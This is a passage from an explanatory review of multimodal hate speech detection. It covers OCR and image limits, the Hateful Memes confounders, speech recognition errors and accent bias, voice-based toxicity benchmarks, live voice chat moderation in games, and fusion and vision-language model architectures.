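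These errors matter less for vision-language models, which take images and text together. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that such models can read a caption without a separate OCR step. But OCR is still the obvious fix for a text-only system, and some images contain little besides writing. In the Pinterest sample, roughly 15% of memes were plain text and 7% were screenshots.

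### Pictures without words

OCR correctly returns an empty string for a drawing without words. A platform can recognise copies of images it has already removed, as Meta does, but a new drawing won't match any of them. A detector that accepts images may miss it too. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested seven detectors on 30 hateful pictures, and two commercial moderation services flagged none of the pictures.

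A text classifier can be used on pictures if another program first describes them in words. *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian et al., 2024) tested this on three collections of memes, using an SVM and a BERT model trained on about 107,000 text posts from nine hate speech datasets, as well as Perspective API. From the writing on the memes alone, the SVM reached a macro-F1 of 0.41 to 0.45, BERT 0.48 to 0.53 and Perspective 0.45 to 0.52. Adding machine-written descriptions of the pictures raised these scores by at most 0.05, and in a few cases not at all. All the memes had writing on them, so the experiment didn't test whether a description can replace that writing.

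An image description does little to help a text classifier if it names the objects but leaves out the insult. "A cartoon of a man with a large nose" may accurately describe an antisemitic caricature without containing a hateful word. *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* (Hee, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) identifies this loss of information as a common weakness of methods that turn images into text. It also describes a newer approach that prompts a vision-language model with specific questions about the picture. This should produce better descriptions, but it relies on that second model to interpret the image.

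Research datasets contain little wordless hate. For *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) had annotators record whether they based each label on the text, the image or both. The image alone determined the label for 25 (1.1%) of the 2,329 tweets labelled as hateful, counterspeech or reclaimed language. But the tweets came from a collection that other researchers had built by searching for words associated with hate. That search would have missed a hateful drawing with a neutral caption, so the 1.1% doesn't show how common such drawings are online.

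### Harmless words on a harmless picture

The hardest memes for a text classifier combine a harmless caption with a harmless picture. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrate this with a mean but not hateful meme that puts "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The same words over a picture of roses are a compliment. Memes found online work this way too. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a collection of 5,000 Arabic memes, includes examples that are hateful or harmless only because of how the caption and picture combine.

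Pairs like this limit any classifier that receives only the caption. When a hateful meme and a harmless one share a caption, the classifier receives the same input for both and must give them the same label. It therefore either misses the hateful meme or wrongly flags the harmless one. Its accuracy on such pairs is 50%, and neither more training data nor a better language model can change that. The same limit applies to a classifier that receives only the picture, when a hateful meme and a harmless one share a picture and differ in their captions.

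Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset around this argument. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, which yielded 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators then removed memes that weren't in English, contained slurs (which are hateful whatever the picture), or broke other content rules. That left about 46,000 candidates. For each one, annotators looked for a stock photo that preserved the meaning. If they found one, they rebuilt the meme with it, and if not, they discarded the meme. Their tool recorded the caption as text, so the challenge didn't require OCR.

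Other annotators rated the rebuilt memes for hatefulness. For each hateful one, the team tried to make "benign confounders", harmless versions with the smallest possible change. One kind keeps the caption and replaces the picture, like the roses in place of the skunk. The other keeps the picture and replaces the caption, for example with "skunks have a very particular smell". If no new caption could make a meme harmless, the team concluded that the picture was hateful by itself. If no new picture could, the caption was probably hateful by itself, although the annotators might have failed to find a suitable picture. When only one part of a meme was hateful, it was nearly always the caption.

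The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, and 10% are hateful in the picture or caption alone. The rest are harmless: 20% reuse a caption with a new picture, 20% reuse a picture with a new caption, and 10% are unrelated memes. If each meme with a reused caption appears in the test alongside its hateful original, these pairs make up 40% of the test. A caption-only classifier would label both memes in a pair the same way and get one wrong, so it could score at most 80%. Real classifiers should do worse, because most of the other hateful memes also have captions that sound harmless.

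The original results from 2020 are below. Guessing would give 50%.

| Input | System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | Image network | 52.7% |
| Caption only | BERT | 62.8% |
| Both, with the two scores averaged | Image network and BERT | 63.2% |
| Both, processed together | Visual BERT, the best of the models tested | 69.5% |
| Both | Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

Averaging the scores added almost nothing to the caption-only result, and a little arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a system adds a caption score g and a picture score h, and flags any meme whose total is above c. (Averaging amounts to the same thing with a different threshold.) Kiela and colleagues have a second example, "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed. The system should flag the "smell" caption with the skunk and the "love" caption with the tumbleweed. Assume that both memes are harmless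 if the pictures change places. The two mean memes need a combined total above 2c:

g(smell) + h(skunk) + g(love) + h(tumbleweed) > 2c

The two harmless memes need a combined total of at most 2c, but they consist of the same four scores:

g(smell) + h(tumbleweed) + g(love) + h(skunk) ≤ 2c

The two conditions can't both hold, so no choice of scores works. The system has to process the caption and picture together, as Visual BERT does. Newer models do this much better. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.80 on this dataset for a model that reasons about both parts, compared with 0.53 for the best tested model that used only one.

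*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that annotators had made most of the dataset's hateful memes harmless just by writing a caption that described the picture. A text classifier could therefore learn that plain descriptions are harmless, which would raise its score without making it better at interpreting memes. Kirk and colleagues add that the team that won Facebook's competition exploited a statistical bias in how the dataset was made.

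"Image-only" scores on memes also need careful interpretation. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), an image-only version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, scored much higher than the text-only version on the same dataset. According to the paper, this is probably because CLIP can read the caption printed on the picture. If so, the image-only model had access to both the picture and the text.

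### Images that depend on the surrounding post

A classifier may read a meme's caption and picture perfectly and still lack the context it needs to interpret them. *MemeReaCon* (2025) collected memes together with the text of the post and the top comments, because the same meme can mean different things in a forum for programmers' jokes and in a general community. The post's title, the community's habits and the earlier conversation can all change the meaning.

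This sort of context is mostly text, so a developer can give a text classifier more of it. In the empty street example, the thread about driving GROUP out of town would be very informative even without the photo. But the developer has to decide how much of the thread to include, and a longer input brings in other people's hateful comments, which could lead the classifier to flag a harmless reply.

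People also have trouble when context is missing. In Botelho and colleagues' study, annotators with at least four weeks of training agreed on only 29% of hateful tweets and 14% of tweets with reclaimed slurs before an expert settled the disagreements. They disagreed mainly because the judgement often depended on the wider situation.

A picture sometimes supplies context for the words. Gomez, Gibert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications*, trained a model on the images from tweets, most of which contained offensive terms. The images it rated least hateful were portraits of people from minorities, apparently because members of these groups often use the terms without hostility. Using images this way could help with reclaimed slurs, but the platform would be treating people's appearance as evidence of what they meant, which has the same problem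 as guessing a user's sexuality from a profile.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The Hateful Memes results suggest that a detector needs the picture, but Gomez and colleagues found that adding the image barely helped on MMHS150K, a collection of 150,000 tweets that each contain text and an image. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A network given only the tweet's text reached 0.732, and one given only the image reached 0.589. Their best combined model, which was also given any writing that OCR found in the image, reached 0.734.

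Botelho and colleagues relabelled 5,000 of these tweets with trained annotators and tested newer models on them. The image-only model had an F1 of 0.544, the best text model 0.754 and the combined model 0.771. In a test of 502 tweets, the combined model classified about ten more correctly than the text model. The text model was better at recognising hate, correctly classifying 94.1% of implicitly hateful tweets against the combined model's 89.9%. Images apparently helped more with tweets that weren't hateful, of which the combined model classified 73.2% correctly against the text model's 67.8%.

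*Decoding Digital Discourse Through Multimodal Text and Image Machine Learning Models*, a later study by Nguyen, Yue and colleagues, found much the same with 8,521 posts from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. For detecting hate, text alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.65, while models combining text and images gave 0.59 to 0.64. The combined models reached 0.73 to 0.79 after the team rebalanced the training data and added topic information. The team didn't make the same changes to the text-only model, however, so the images may have had little to do with the improvement.

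Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose their data. Gomez and colleagues collected only tweets that contained at least one of 51 terms common in hateful tweets, so they selected every tweet by its text. They also discarded 23% of the collected tweets because the image was mostly writing, such as a screenshot of another tweet. This removed many of the images for which OCR would have been most useful. Crowdworkers then labelled the rest, and some of them marked a tweet as hateful as soon as they saw a slur. A text model can do the same without the picture. Gomez and colleagues themselves blame inconsistent labels, the many ways words and pictures interact, and a shortage of tweets that are hateful only when the words and picture are combined.

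Kiela and colleagues removed slurs, kept only memes, and added harmless versions designed to keep the caption alone from revealing whether a meme was hateful. They chose to make 40% of their test set memes that are hateful only when the image and caption are combined, so that figure doesn't show how common such memes are on Facebook.

Training on data like this doesn't guarantee that a model will use the picture. Aggarwal and colleagues took 100 hateful memes of well-known people and made harmless versions by changing either the person or the caption. A model that used both picture and caption, trained on the Hateful Memes data, had a macro-F1 of 0.75 when the caption had changed, but only 0.43 when the person had. The team also measured how the model's output changed when they hid parts of each meme, and found that the caption accounted for an average of 83% of the output across the three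 collections. The model's design may be partly responsible, since it processed the caption and picture separately and combined them only near the end.

Jennifer and colleagues concluded that pictures carry more information than captions, but the sources of their data may explain this. In that experiment's training data, all the hateful memes came from 4chan and all the harmless ones from Facebook's dataset, so the model could do well partly by recognising the source. The two sources differ enough that, in a separate test, a model trained on Facebook's memes caught only 24% of the hateful memes from 4chan, while models trained on 4chan memes caught at least 93%.

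A detector's recall on hateful images is an average over the four cases, weighted by how common each one is:

recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄

Here p is a case's share of all hateful images and r is the detector's recall on that case. Suppose that a text classifier with OCR catches 70% of hateful writing in images, none of the hateful wordless pictures, 20% of hateful combinations and 30% of images that depend on the post. If these four cases make up 80%, 5%, 10% and 5% of hateful images, the classifier catches about 60% of the total. If they make up 20%, 10%, 60% and 10%, it catches 29%. A platform could estimate its own shares by labelling a random sample of its images. It could not estimate them from a collection that researchers chose for its words or built to defeat text classifiers.

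## What transcription loses in speech and live voice chat

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and its mistakes weaken the classifier in much the same way as OCR mistakes do for writing in images. A transcript also leaves out the meaning conveyed by tone of voice. In a live conversation, an insult has usually reached its target before any program has transcribed it.

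### From sound to a verdict

The usual system is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser feeds a text-based classifier:

1. Split the recording. Software cuts the sound at pauses and, if several people are talking, tries to separate the speakers.
2. Measure the sound. The recogniser computes how much energy each short slice of sound has in a range of frequency bands.
3. Write the text. In Whisper, a widely used family of open recognisers from OpenAI, one neural network turns these measurements into vectors. A second writes the transcript piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation given the sound and the words so far.
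4. Classify the text. The classifier treats the transcript like a typed comment.

The cascade has three weaknesses: the recogniser gets some words wrong, the transcript omits the tone of voice, and every step takes time.

A simple formula gives the cost of the wrong words. Suppose that a hateful message depends on one decisive word, such as a slur. Let e be the chance that the recogniser mishears it, r the classifier's recall when the word is in the transcript, and r' its recall when the word is missing. Then

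recall = (1 − e)r + e·r'

Suppose a speech recogniser gets the slur wrong in 20% of hateful messages (e = 0.2), and a text classifier catches 80% of messages when the slur is transcribed correctly (r = 0.8) but 10% when it isn't (r' = 0.1). The classifier would then catch 80% of these messages as text and 66% as speech (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). The loss is e(r − r'), so it depends on the rest of the message as well as on the recogniser. In a long rant, the classifier can miss one slur and still find plenty of other evidence, so r' is nearly as high as r. A three-word insult may contain no other evidence.

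### Which words get lost

Engineers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which compares its transcript with one made by a person:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I count the words that the recogniser replaced, left out and added, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. The best systems on a public leaderboard have an average WER of about 4.4%. But WER counts every word equally. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, give the example of "I was at home". The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error in four words, so both have a WER of 25%, although only the second reverses the meaning. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) argues that such measures obscure real harm, and contrasts errors in slurs and threats with harmless confusions between words that sound alike.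 For a hate speech detector, e is the error rate on the words that matter, which can be much higher than the WER.

The most direct evidence on how transcription affects the detection of hateful words comes from Oshima, Hosoda and Iiguni (2026), in *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models*. They used a speech synthesiser to read out a few hundred hateful sentences from HateXplain, transcribed the audio with Whisper, and used BERT to find and mask the hate-related words. This system masked 36.7% of them. In one example, Whisper replaced a racial slur with a harmless noun that sounds similar, so BERT could not detect it. When the team tuned Whisper on other synthetic hate speech and kept the same method of finding hateful words, the share rose to 54.4%. Recognition errors therefore explain at least some of the misses, and probably a lot of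 them.

These figures don't translate directly into recall, because a classifier can flag a sentence without finding every hateful word in it. The test was also easier than real voice chat in some ways. The synthetic voice was presumably clear, and the team left out sentences containing slang because recognisers struggle to transcribe it. The same synthesiser also produced the speech for both tuning and testing, so part of the improvement may come from adapting the recogniser to that voice.

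Speech recognisers make plenty of errors on real speech, even in good conditions. Harrington and colleagues ran a version of Whisper on five-minute recordings of 13 young men with accents from West Yorkshire or the East Midlands. Each man was recorded alone in a quiet room with his own microphone, yet errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, and 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning. The recogniser also left out an eleven-second stretch of speech.

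The recogniser transcribed religious terms poorly. In one sentence it wrote "seek" for "Sikh", which could hide the target of an insult. It also wrote "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi", a script used for Punjabi, which could make a harmless remark about writing look racist, since comparing people to monkeys is a common racist insult. Recognition errors can therefore lower precision as well as recall.

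### Dialects, noise, slang and invented words

Speech recognisers have much higher error rates for some speakers than for others. In 2020, researchers found that five commercial recognisers had roughly twice the word error rate (WER) for African American speakers as for white speakers, even on identical phrases. To look for the causes, Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two common features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers: dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Leaving out the verb had a larger effect on WER. Dropping the consonant mainly affected recognition of the word in which it occurred and barely changed the WER, so an average score could hide the problem. But if a classifier needs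 that word to identify hate speech, the error may remove all the evidence.

Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall in that study but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, found a similar pattern over time. They tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, and in each dataset compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap in WER ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over the period in only two datasets, and some new systems did far worse on a minority accent than earlier ones. Because the comparison used the worst accent in each dataset, it shows how badly a recogniser can fail a group of speakers, and the average gap across all minority accents would be smaller.

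Under the formula, with r = 0.8 and r' = 0.1 as before, a cascade using the same classifier for both accents would catch 73% of hateful messages in an accent with e = 0.1, but 59% in an accent with e = 0.3.

Harrington and colleagues list earlier studies in which noise, slang, emotional speech, overlapping voices and distance from the microphone made speech recognition worse. All five can occur at once in voice chat during a heated game. Slang is a particular problem because a recogniser tends to output a probable sentence rather than an exact record of the sounds. A newly coined insult is improbable, so the recogniser may replace it with a common word before the text reaches the classifier, whereas a typed insult arrives as the user wrote it.

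Recognisers also add words that nobody said. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people check the transcripts that seven leading recognisers produced from recorded company earnings calls. Depending on the system, 21.4% to 43.8% of the transcripts contained invented text. The team deliberately chose 3,611 difficult clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. More than half of the inventions were a few stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", which are unlikely to change a verdict on hate speech. But a language model classified at least a quarter of each system's inventions as severe distortions of the meaning, which could hide an insult or create one.

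Speech in some languages gets no transcript. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a system may not support Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole. WER can't measure this failure because there is no output to score. In the formula, e is 1 and r' is close to zero, so the cascade catches almost nothing.

### Classifying the sound itself

A developer can avoid the transcript by classifying the vectors that a speech encoder computes from the sound. The simplest design averages them over the length of the clip:

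h = (1/T) · Σₜ vₜ

Here vₜ is the vector for moment t and T is the number of moments. A small network then turns h into a score, much as the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT does for text. Because no program has to choose a word, the vectors can preserve evidence of an unclear slur, along with paralinguistic cues, which are the things a voice conveys apart from the words, such as tone, stress, speed and emotion. But averaging emphasises whatever lasts throughout the clip, such as an angry voice, and weakens the signal from a single short word.

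*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do this in many languages. Its dataset has 20,000 labelled clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. The classifier adds three small layers to SONAR, an encoder that represents a whole sentence, written or spoken, as one vector. Because SONAR represents sentences in different languages in the same way, a classifier trained only on English and Spanish can also score clips in the other languages.

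The same classifier can take either speech or a Whisper transcript as input. On the English test set, its AUC was 0.63 from speech and 0.75 from transcripts. Averaged over all 30 languages, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.79 from speech and 0.80 from transcripts. In Dutch, speech did much better, with 0.87 against 0.76. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that transcript quality varies between languages. If so, skipping the transcript is most useful where speech recognition is poor. But SONAR was a poor choice for testing the value of tone, because its designers built it to represent what a sentence means, and much of the tone may already be missing from its vectors.

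Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a better test in *ToxicTone*. They labelled 52,062 short clips of Mandarin speech, 16,727 of them as toxic, and trained the same small classifier on the output of several encoders. They also tested existing tools, including ETOX, which checks the transcript against a list of toxic terms.

| Input to the classifier | F1 on toxic clips |
|---|---|
| Transcript, checked against the ETOX word list | 50.5 |
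| Transcript, as a SONAR vector | 57.5 |
| Speech, as a SONAR vector | 54.0 |
| Speech, from the encoder XLS-R | 60.9 |
| Speech, from an emotion encoder | 48.0 |
| Transcript and emotion | 62.5 |
| Transcript, XLS-R and emotion | 64.2 |

The word list had no training on these clips, so it is fairer to compare the trained classifiers with each other. Adding emotion to the transcript raised F1 by 5.0 points, and adding XLS-R raised it by another 1.7. Emotion alone did worse than any other trained classifier, so an angry or sarcastic tone seems to be useful mainly for interpreting the words. Using sound doesn't guarantee a better result. In the table, speech scored lower than the transcript when both went through SONAR, and higher only with XLS-R.

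ToxiAlert-Bench separates words from voice more deliberately. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) labelled its 32,561 English clips by the source of any toxicity. Of these, 6,953 are toxic only in their words, 6,728 only in the voice and 2,551 in both. The rest are safe. Their model, ToxiAlert, uses a speech encoder with two outputs. One estimates whether the toxicity comes from the words, the voice or both, and the other assigns the clip to one of seven toxic categories or marks it as safe. The table gives percentages for ToxiAlert and five other systems.

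| System | Trained on this dataset | Correct on toxic or safe | Macro-F1 over categories | Discrimination clips put in that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | yes | 86.3 | 69.7 | 39.3 |
| DeToxy | yes | 85.7 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | no | 75.4 | 57.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | no | 64.5 | 39.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | no | 60.4 | 19.2 | 9.7 |
| Yidun, a commercial service | no | 50.5 | – | – |

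About half of the test clips are safe, so Yidun did little better than a program that never flags anything. ToxiAlert's lead over the general-purpose models partly reflects its training on similar clips, and those models are well behind the strongest of late 2026. DeToxy is a more informative comparison because the team trained it on the same data. ToxiAlert beat it by only 0.6 points at simply judging whether a clip is toxic.

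### How much hate is only in the voice

The last column matters most for hate speech, and ToxiAlert's lead is very small there. It put about eight more of the test set's 257 discrimination clips in the right category than Gemini did. A system that put a clip in the wrong category may still have flagged it, for example as violence. ToxiAlert did best on sarcasm, horror and sexual content, categorizing more than 80% of the clips of each kind correctly.

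Every clip that is toxic through voice alone is labelled as sarcasm, horror or sexual content, the only categories in which Ba and colleagues say they consistently found such toxicity. Of the 1,282 discrimination clips, 1,005 are toxic only in their words and 277 in both words and voice. But hate can be in the voice alone, as when someone praises a group in a sneering voice or imitates its accent to mock it. The dataset might file the first of these under sarcasm. Because no discrimination clip is toxic through voice alone, the benchmark can't measure how well a detector would catch such cases.

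Most of the voice-only clips are also artificial. The researchers had GPT-4o write harmlessly worded sentences, then used a speech synthesiser with selectable characters to perform them in a sarcastic, frightening or sexual voice. The resulting 6,408 toxic clips would make up as much as 95% of the voice-only total. ToxiAlert classified 97.6% of the voice-only horror clips correctly, but it may partly have learned to recognise the synthesiser's horror characters. People who spread hate in voice chat are unlikely to sound like those characters.

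ToxicTone uses real speech, but its makers selected the clips by their words. They ran a text-based classifier on the transcripts of about 770,000 clips and kept almost exclusively those that scored above 0.75 for toxicity. This would have removed most clips with polite words and a hostile tone, so the dataset probably underestimates how often the voice alone is toxic. But the selection also makes text look less reliable. Annotators judged about two thirds of the remaining clips to be harmless, so nearly all the harmless clips are ones that a text classifier had already scored as toxic. Tone may be unusually helpful for identifying those. The two effects work in opposite directions, so the 6.7-point gain from adding sound could be too high or too low for ordinary conversation. Hate speech is also only one of six kinds of toxicity in ToxicTone, and Luo and colleagues give no separate score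 for it.

Costa-jussà and colleagues also selected clips by their transcripts and warn that this may have biased their data towards toxicity in the words. The choice is understandable because toxic speech is rare and listening to hundreds of thousands of random clips is expensive. But it repeats the problem with image datasets gathered by searching for hateful words.

These studies make a good case for adding sound to toxicity detectors, but a weaker one for adding it to hate speech detectors. Most spoken hate that researchers have collected is hateful in its words, and a better speech recogniser could recover much of the loss in those cases. Oshima and colleagues improved results further by passing the speech encoder's output directly to a language model, which transcribed the speech and masked the hateful words in one step. It masked 58.6% of them, compared with 54.4% for the tuned cascade,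 though it also masked some words unnecessarily.

### Live chat in virtual reality

Speed matters more in live chat than in recorded speech. *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, a company white paper by Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), estimates that a small system that transcribes speech and then classifies the text takes 250 to 320 milliseconds, whereas their classifier works directly from the sound and takes 90 to 120. They built it to detect malicious commands to voice assistants and tested it on studio recordings, so its high accuracy doesn't show how well it would detect hate speech. Four of the seven malicious clips it missed had heavy background noise, which suggests that noise remains a problem even without transcription.

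In *Safe Guard*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2024) measured the delay of a hate speech detector in VRChat, a virtual reality platform where people talk through avatars. The detector sent transcripts to GPT-3.5 while a separate neural network analysed features of the sound. Processing took about 1.5 seconds on average, of which transcription took 0.95 and GPT-3.5 took 0.48. The sound network needed less than a tenth of a second. The system cut the recording at pauses, so it also had to wait for the speaker to pause before it could start processing, and these times exclude that wait.

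A delay of a few seconds hardly matters if the platform wants to mute or suspend the speaker. But to stop the target from hearing the insult, the platform would have to hold back everyone's speech while the software worked, and a delay of more than a second would make conversation awkward. Platforms face the same choice with hateful live streams, which have a larger audience.

The team also tested whether tone could reduce false alarms. They used 204 short YouTube clips and flagged a clip only if GPT-3.5 and the sound network both classified it as hateful.

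| Detector | Recall on hateful clips | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, from the transcript | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Sound network | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Both must agree | 0.53 | 0.01 |

GPT-3.5 did very well on transcripts alone. This may be consistent with Oshima's test, in which 36.7% of hateful words were masked, because a clip of up to 20 seconds can contain many signs of hate, so r' may be close to r, and the system needed only one verdict per clip. Requiring GPT-3.5 and the sound network to agree made recall much worse, since the combined system could catch only what both caught, and the sound network missed nearly half of the hateful clips. A rule that requires a hostile voice can also miss people who express hatred calmly.

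The rule looks more sensible where hate is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 clips are hateful and that the rates in the table hold. GPT-3.5 would catch 95 of them and raise about 6,000 false alarms. With the sound network, the system would catch 53 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Precision is very low in both cases, at 1.6% and 5%, but human moderators would have far fewer clips to check with the second system. A platform would have to decide whether the reduced workload justifies missing 42 more hateful clips.

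### Deployed systems in games

Game companies already moderate voice chat at a much larger scale, but they publish few figures on its accuracy. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has released an open voice classifier. Xu and colleagues report that its approach combines a text filter with analysis of the sound and covers profanity, sexual content, racism and bullying. They give its average precision as 94.48%. Average precision summarises precision across many thresholds and depends on how common toxic clips are in the test set. A parent or regulator therefore can't use it to work out what share of racist remarks the classifier catches in live chat, or how often it wrongly flags an innocent player.

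Activision uses Modulate's ToxMod system in its shooting game *Call of Duty*. ToxMod analyses emotion and volume as well as a transcript. In *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025) studied a month of ToxMod's output from late 2023, covering 207 million player-matches (one player in one match). ToxMod flagged something toxic in about 0.037% of them, or roughly 77,000. With about 13 players in a match, that is about one flagged player in every 200 matches.

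Abuse may be more common than this figure suggests. ToxMod supported only English at the time, and Morrier and colleagues had no independent labels to check what it missed or wrongly flagged. Many players may have had their microphones off. The figure also covers toxicity in general, not just hate speech.

Analysing every voice is expensive, so an operator may choose whom to monitor at the start of each match. In the team's model, monitoring costs c and detecting a toxic player is worth 1. If the chance that a player will be toxic is p, the expected gain from monitoring is

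p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = p − c

The operator should therefore monitor the player when p is greater than c. The researchers estimated p from information available before the match, such as the player's skill, recent reports against the player, and whether friends were on the same team. Their algorithm also monitored some players for whom the estimate was uncertain, to improve later estimates. For any given amount of monitoring, it found more of the players ToxMod had flagged than simpler rules based on each player's past behaviour did.

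Selective monitoring saves money, but the detector never receives the speech of the players it skips. If m is the share of hateful messages spoken by monitored players, the formula becomes

recall = m · [(1 − e)r + e·r']

With m = 0.7 and the earlier values, recall falls from 66% to 46%. Improving the recogniser or the classifier would not recover the unmonitored messages, even though the platform could have accessed them.

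### The privacy cost of recording speech

Unlike a typed chat, a spoken conversation usually leaves no record unless someone records it, so to moderate it a platform has to capture speech that people may have expected to be private. A voice can identify the speaker and hint at age, origin and mood, and a microphone may pick up relatives or friends who never agreed to the platform's terms. Deleting the recording soon afterwards would reduce these risks, but the software would still have processed the speech.

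Safe Guard stores what a player has said and when, along with the player's attitude and apparent mood, so that it can interpret later remarks in context. This might help it distinguish a joke from an attack, but it also creates records on people who have done nothing wrong. Selective monitoring covers fewer players, but it does not choose them at random. In the *Call of Duty* data, players with friends on their team were more likely to be flagged, so an efficient system would monitor conversations between friends more closely.

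Collecting training data raises a related problem. For *RedVox* (2026), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues had people record unsafe and stereotyped requests in five languages, then surveyed them about the experience. The participants, who had to speak harmful language in their own voices, described personal and privacy tensions. Synthetic speech avoids this, but a detector trained and tested on synthetic voices may perform much worse on real ones.

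## How well models that combine text, image and sound perform

A detector that processes words, pictures and sound together can use evidence that OCR and speech recognition discard. This clearly improves detection in videos, although the words still supply most of the evidence. On memes, accuracy ranges from about 90% to little better than guessing, depending largely on how researchers chose the memes.

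### Early and late fusion

A combined detector starts with encoders, networks already trained on a large amount of text, images or sound. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the detector then merges the vectors, a step called fusion. *MM-HSD* (Céspedes-Sarrias, Collado-Capell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In late fusion, each input goes through its own network and the detector merges the results just before the final classification. In early fusion, the detector merges the inputs before most of the analysis, so that the analysis can use detailed relations between them. Researchers don't always use these terms consistently. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (Koushik, Kanojia and Treharne, 2025) counts joining the encoders' vectors end to end as early fusion, while *MM-HSD* describes the same system as late fusion.

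Suppose that a detector joins a caption vector E₁ and a picture vector E₂ and applies a single linear layer:

w·[E₁; E₂] + b = w₁·E₁ + w₂·E₂ + b

The result is again a caption score plus a picture score, so this detector can't correctly classify both the skunk and tumbleweed memes and all their harmless versions. With more layers, the network can learn combinations of caption and picture, but it needs enough examples to learn them from. Another option is to multiply the two vectors number by number before the linear layer, so that the effect of each number from the caption depends on the matching number from the picture.

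Cross-modal attention lets one input select the relevant parts of another:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q holds vectors from one input, such as on-screen text, while K and V hold vectors from the others, such as speech and video frames. The product QKᵀ measures how well each vector in Q matches each vector in K, and d is the number of entries in each K vector. Softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the vectors in V. The output for an on-screen word can therefore include information from the speech and frames most relevant to it.

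### Classifiers built on CLIP

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. Training moved the vectors of matching images and text closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. A developer can therefore directly compare a picture and a caption to see how well they match, but a close match doesn't show whether the meme is hateful, so the developer trains a classifier on top of CLIP.

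Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, describe a small example:

1. CLIP turns the picture and the caption into vectors of 512 numbers each. Its own weights stay fixed.
2. Two small trained networks condense these into vectors of 128 numbers, h₁ for the picture and h₂ for the caption.
3. Another small network looks at both and computes a gate g between 0 and 1.
4. The detector computes g·h₁ + (1 − g)·h₂ and passes the result to its final layers, which classify the meme.

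GatedCLIP's gate averaged 0.68 on memes with hateful imagery and 0.35 on memes with hateful wording, so it shifted weight towards the more informative input. This shift is less useful for the skunk meme, where neither the image nor the wording is hateful by itself. On the Hateful Memes validation set, GatedCLIP reached an AUC of 0.66, against 0.49 for a classifier that averaged CLIP's two vectors. But 0.49 is slightly worse than chance, which suggests that the baseline was poorly trained. Koushik and colleagues got 0.61 on the test set just by joining CLIP's vectors.

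Models built on CLIP can do much better than simple fusion. Koushik and colleagues list published AUCs of 0.858 for Hate-CLIPper, which models how picture and caption features interact, and 0.867 for a version that also retrieves similar memes. The best score on their list, 0.892, came from a system that uses a 55-billion-parameter language model and separate tools for reading text and recognising objects. Most of the improvement over simple fusion therefore came without a model that large.

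### Vision-language models prompted with a policy

A vision-language model (VLM) needs no separate classifier. *Beyond Hate* (2026) outlines the usual design, in which the model encodes the image as visual tokens and processes them together with the text tokens in one language model. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. The developer adds a policy and a question, and the model answers "hateful" or "not hateful", often with a reason. As with gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer changes the policy by editing the prompt. The prompt can include a few labelled memes as examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting).

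Zero-shot results have improved. Koushik and colleagues list AUCs of 0.57 to 0.62 on Hateful Memes for four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classified 74.2% of the test memes correctly without training on the dataset. Its accuracy was well above that of the 2020 models, but about ten points below that of the trained annotators in the original study.

### High scores that don't transfer

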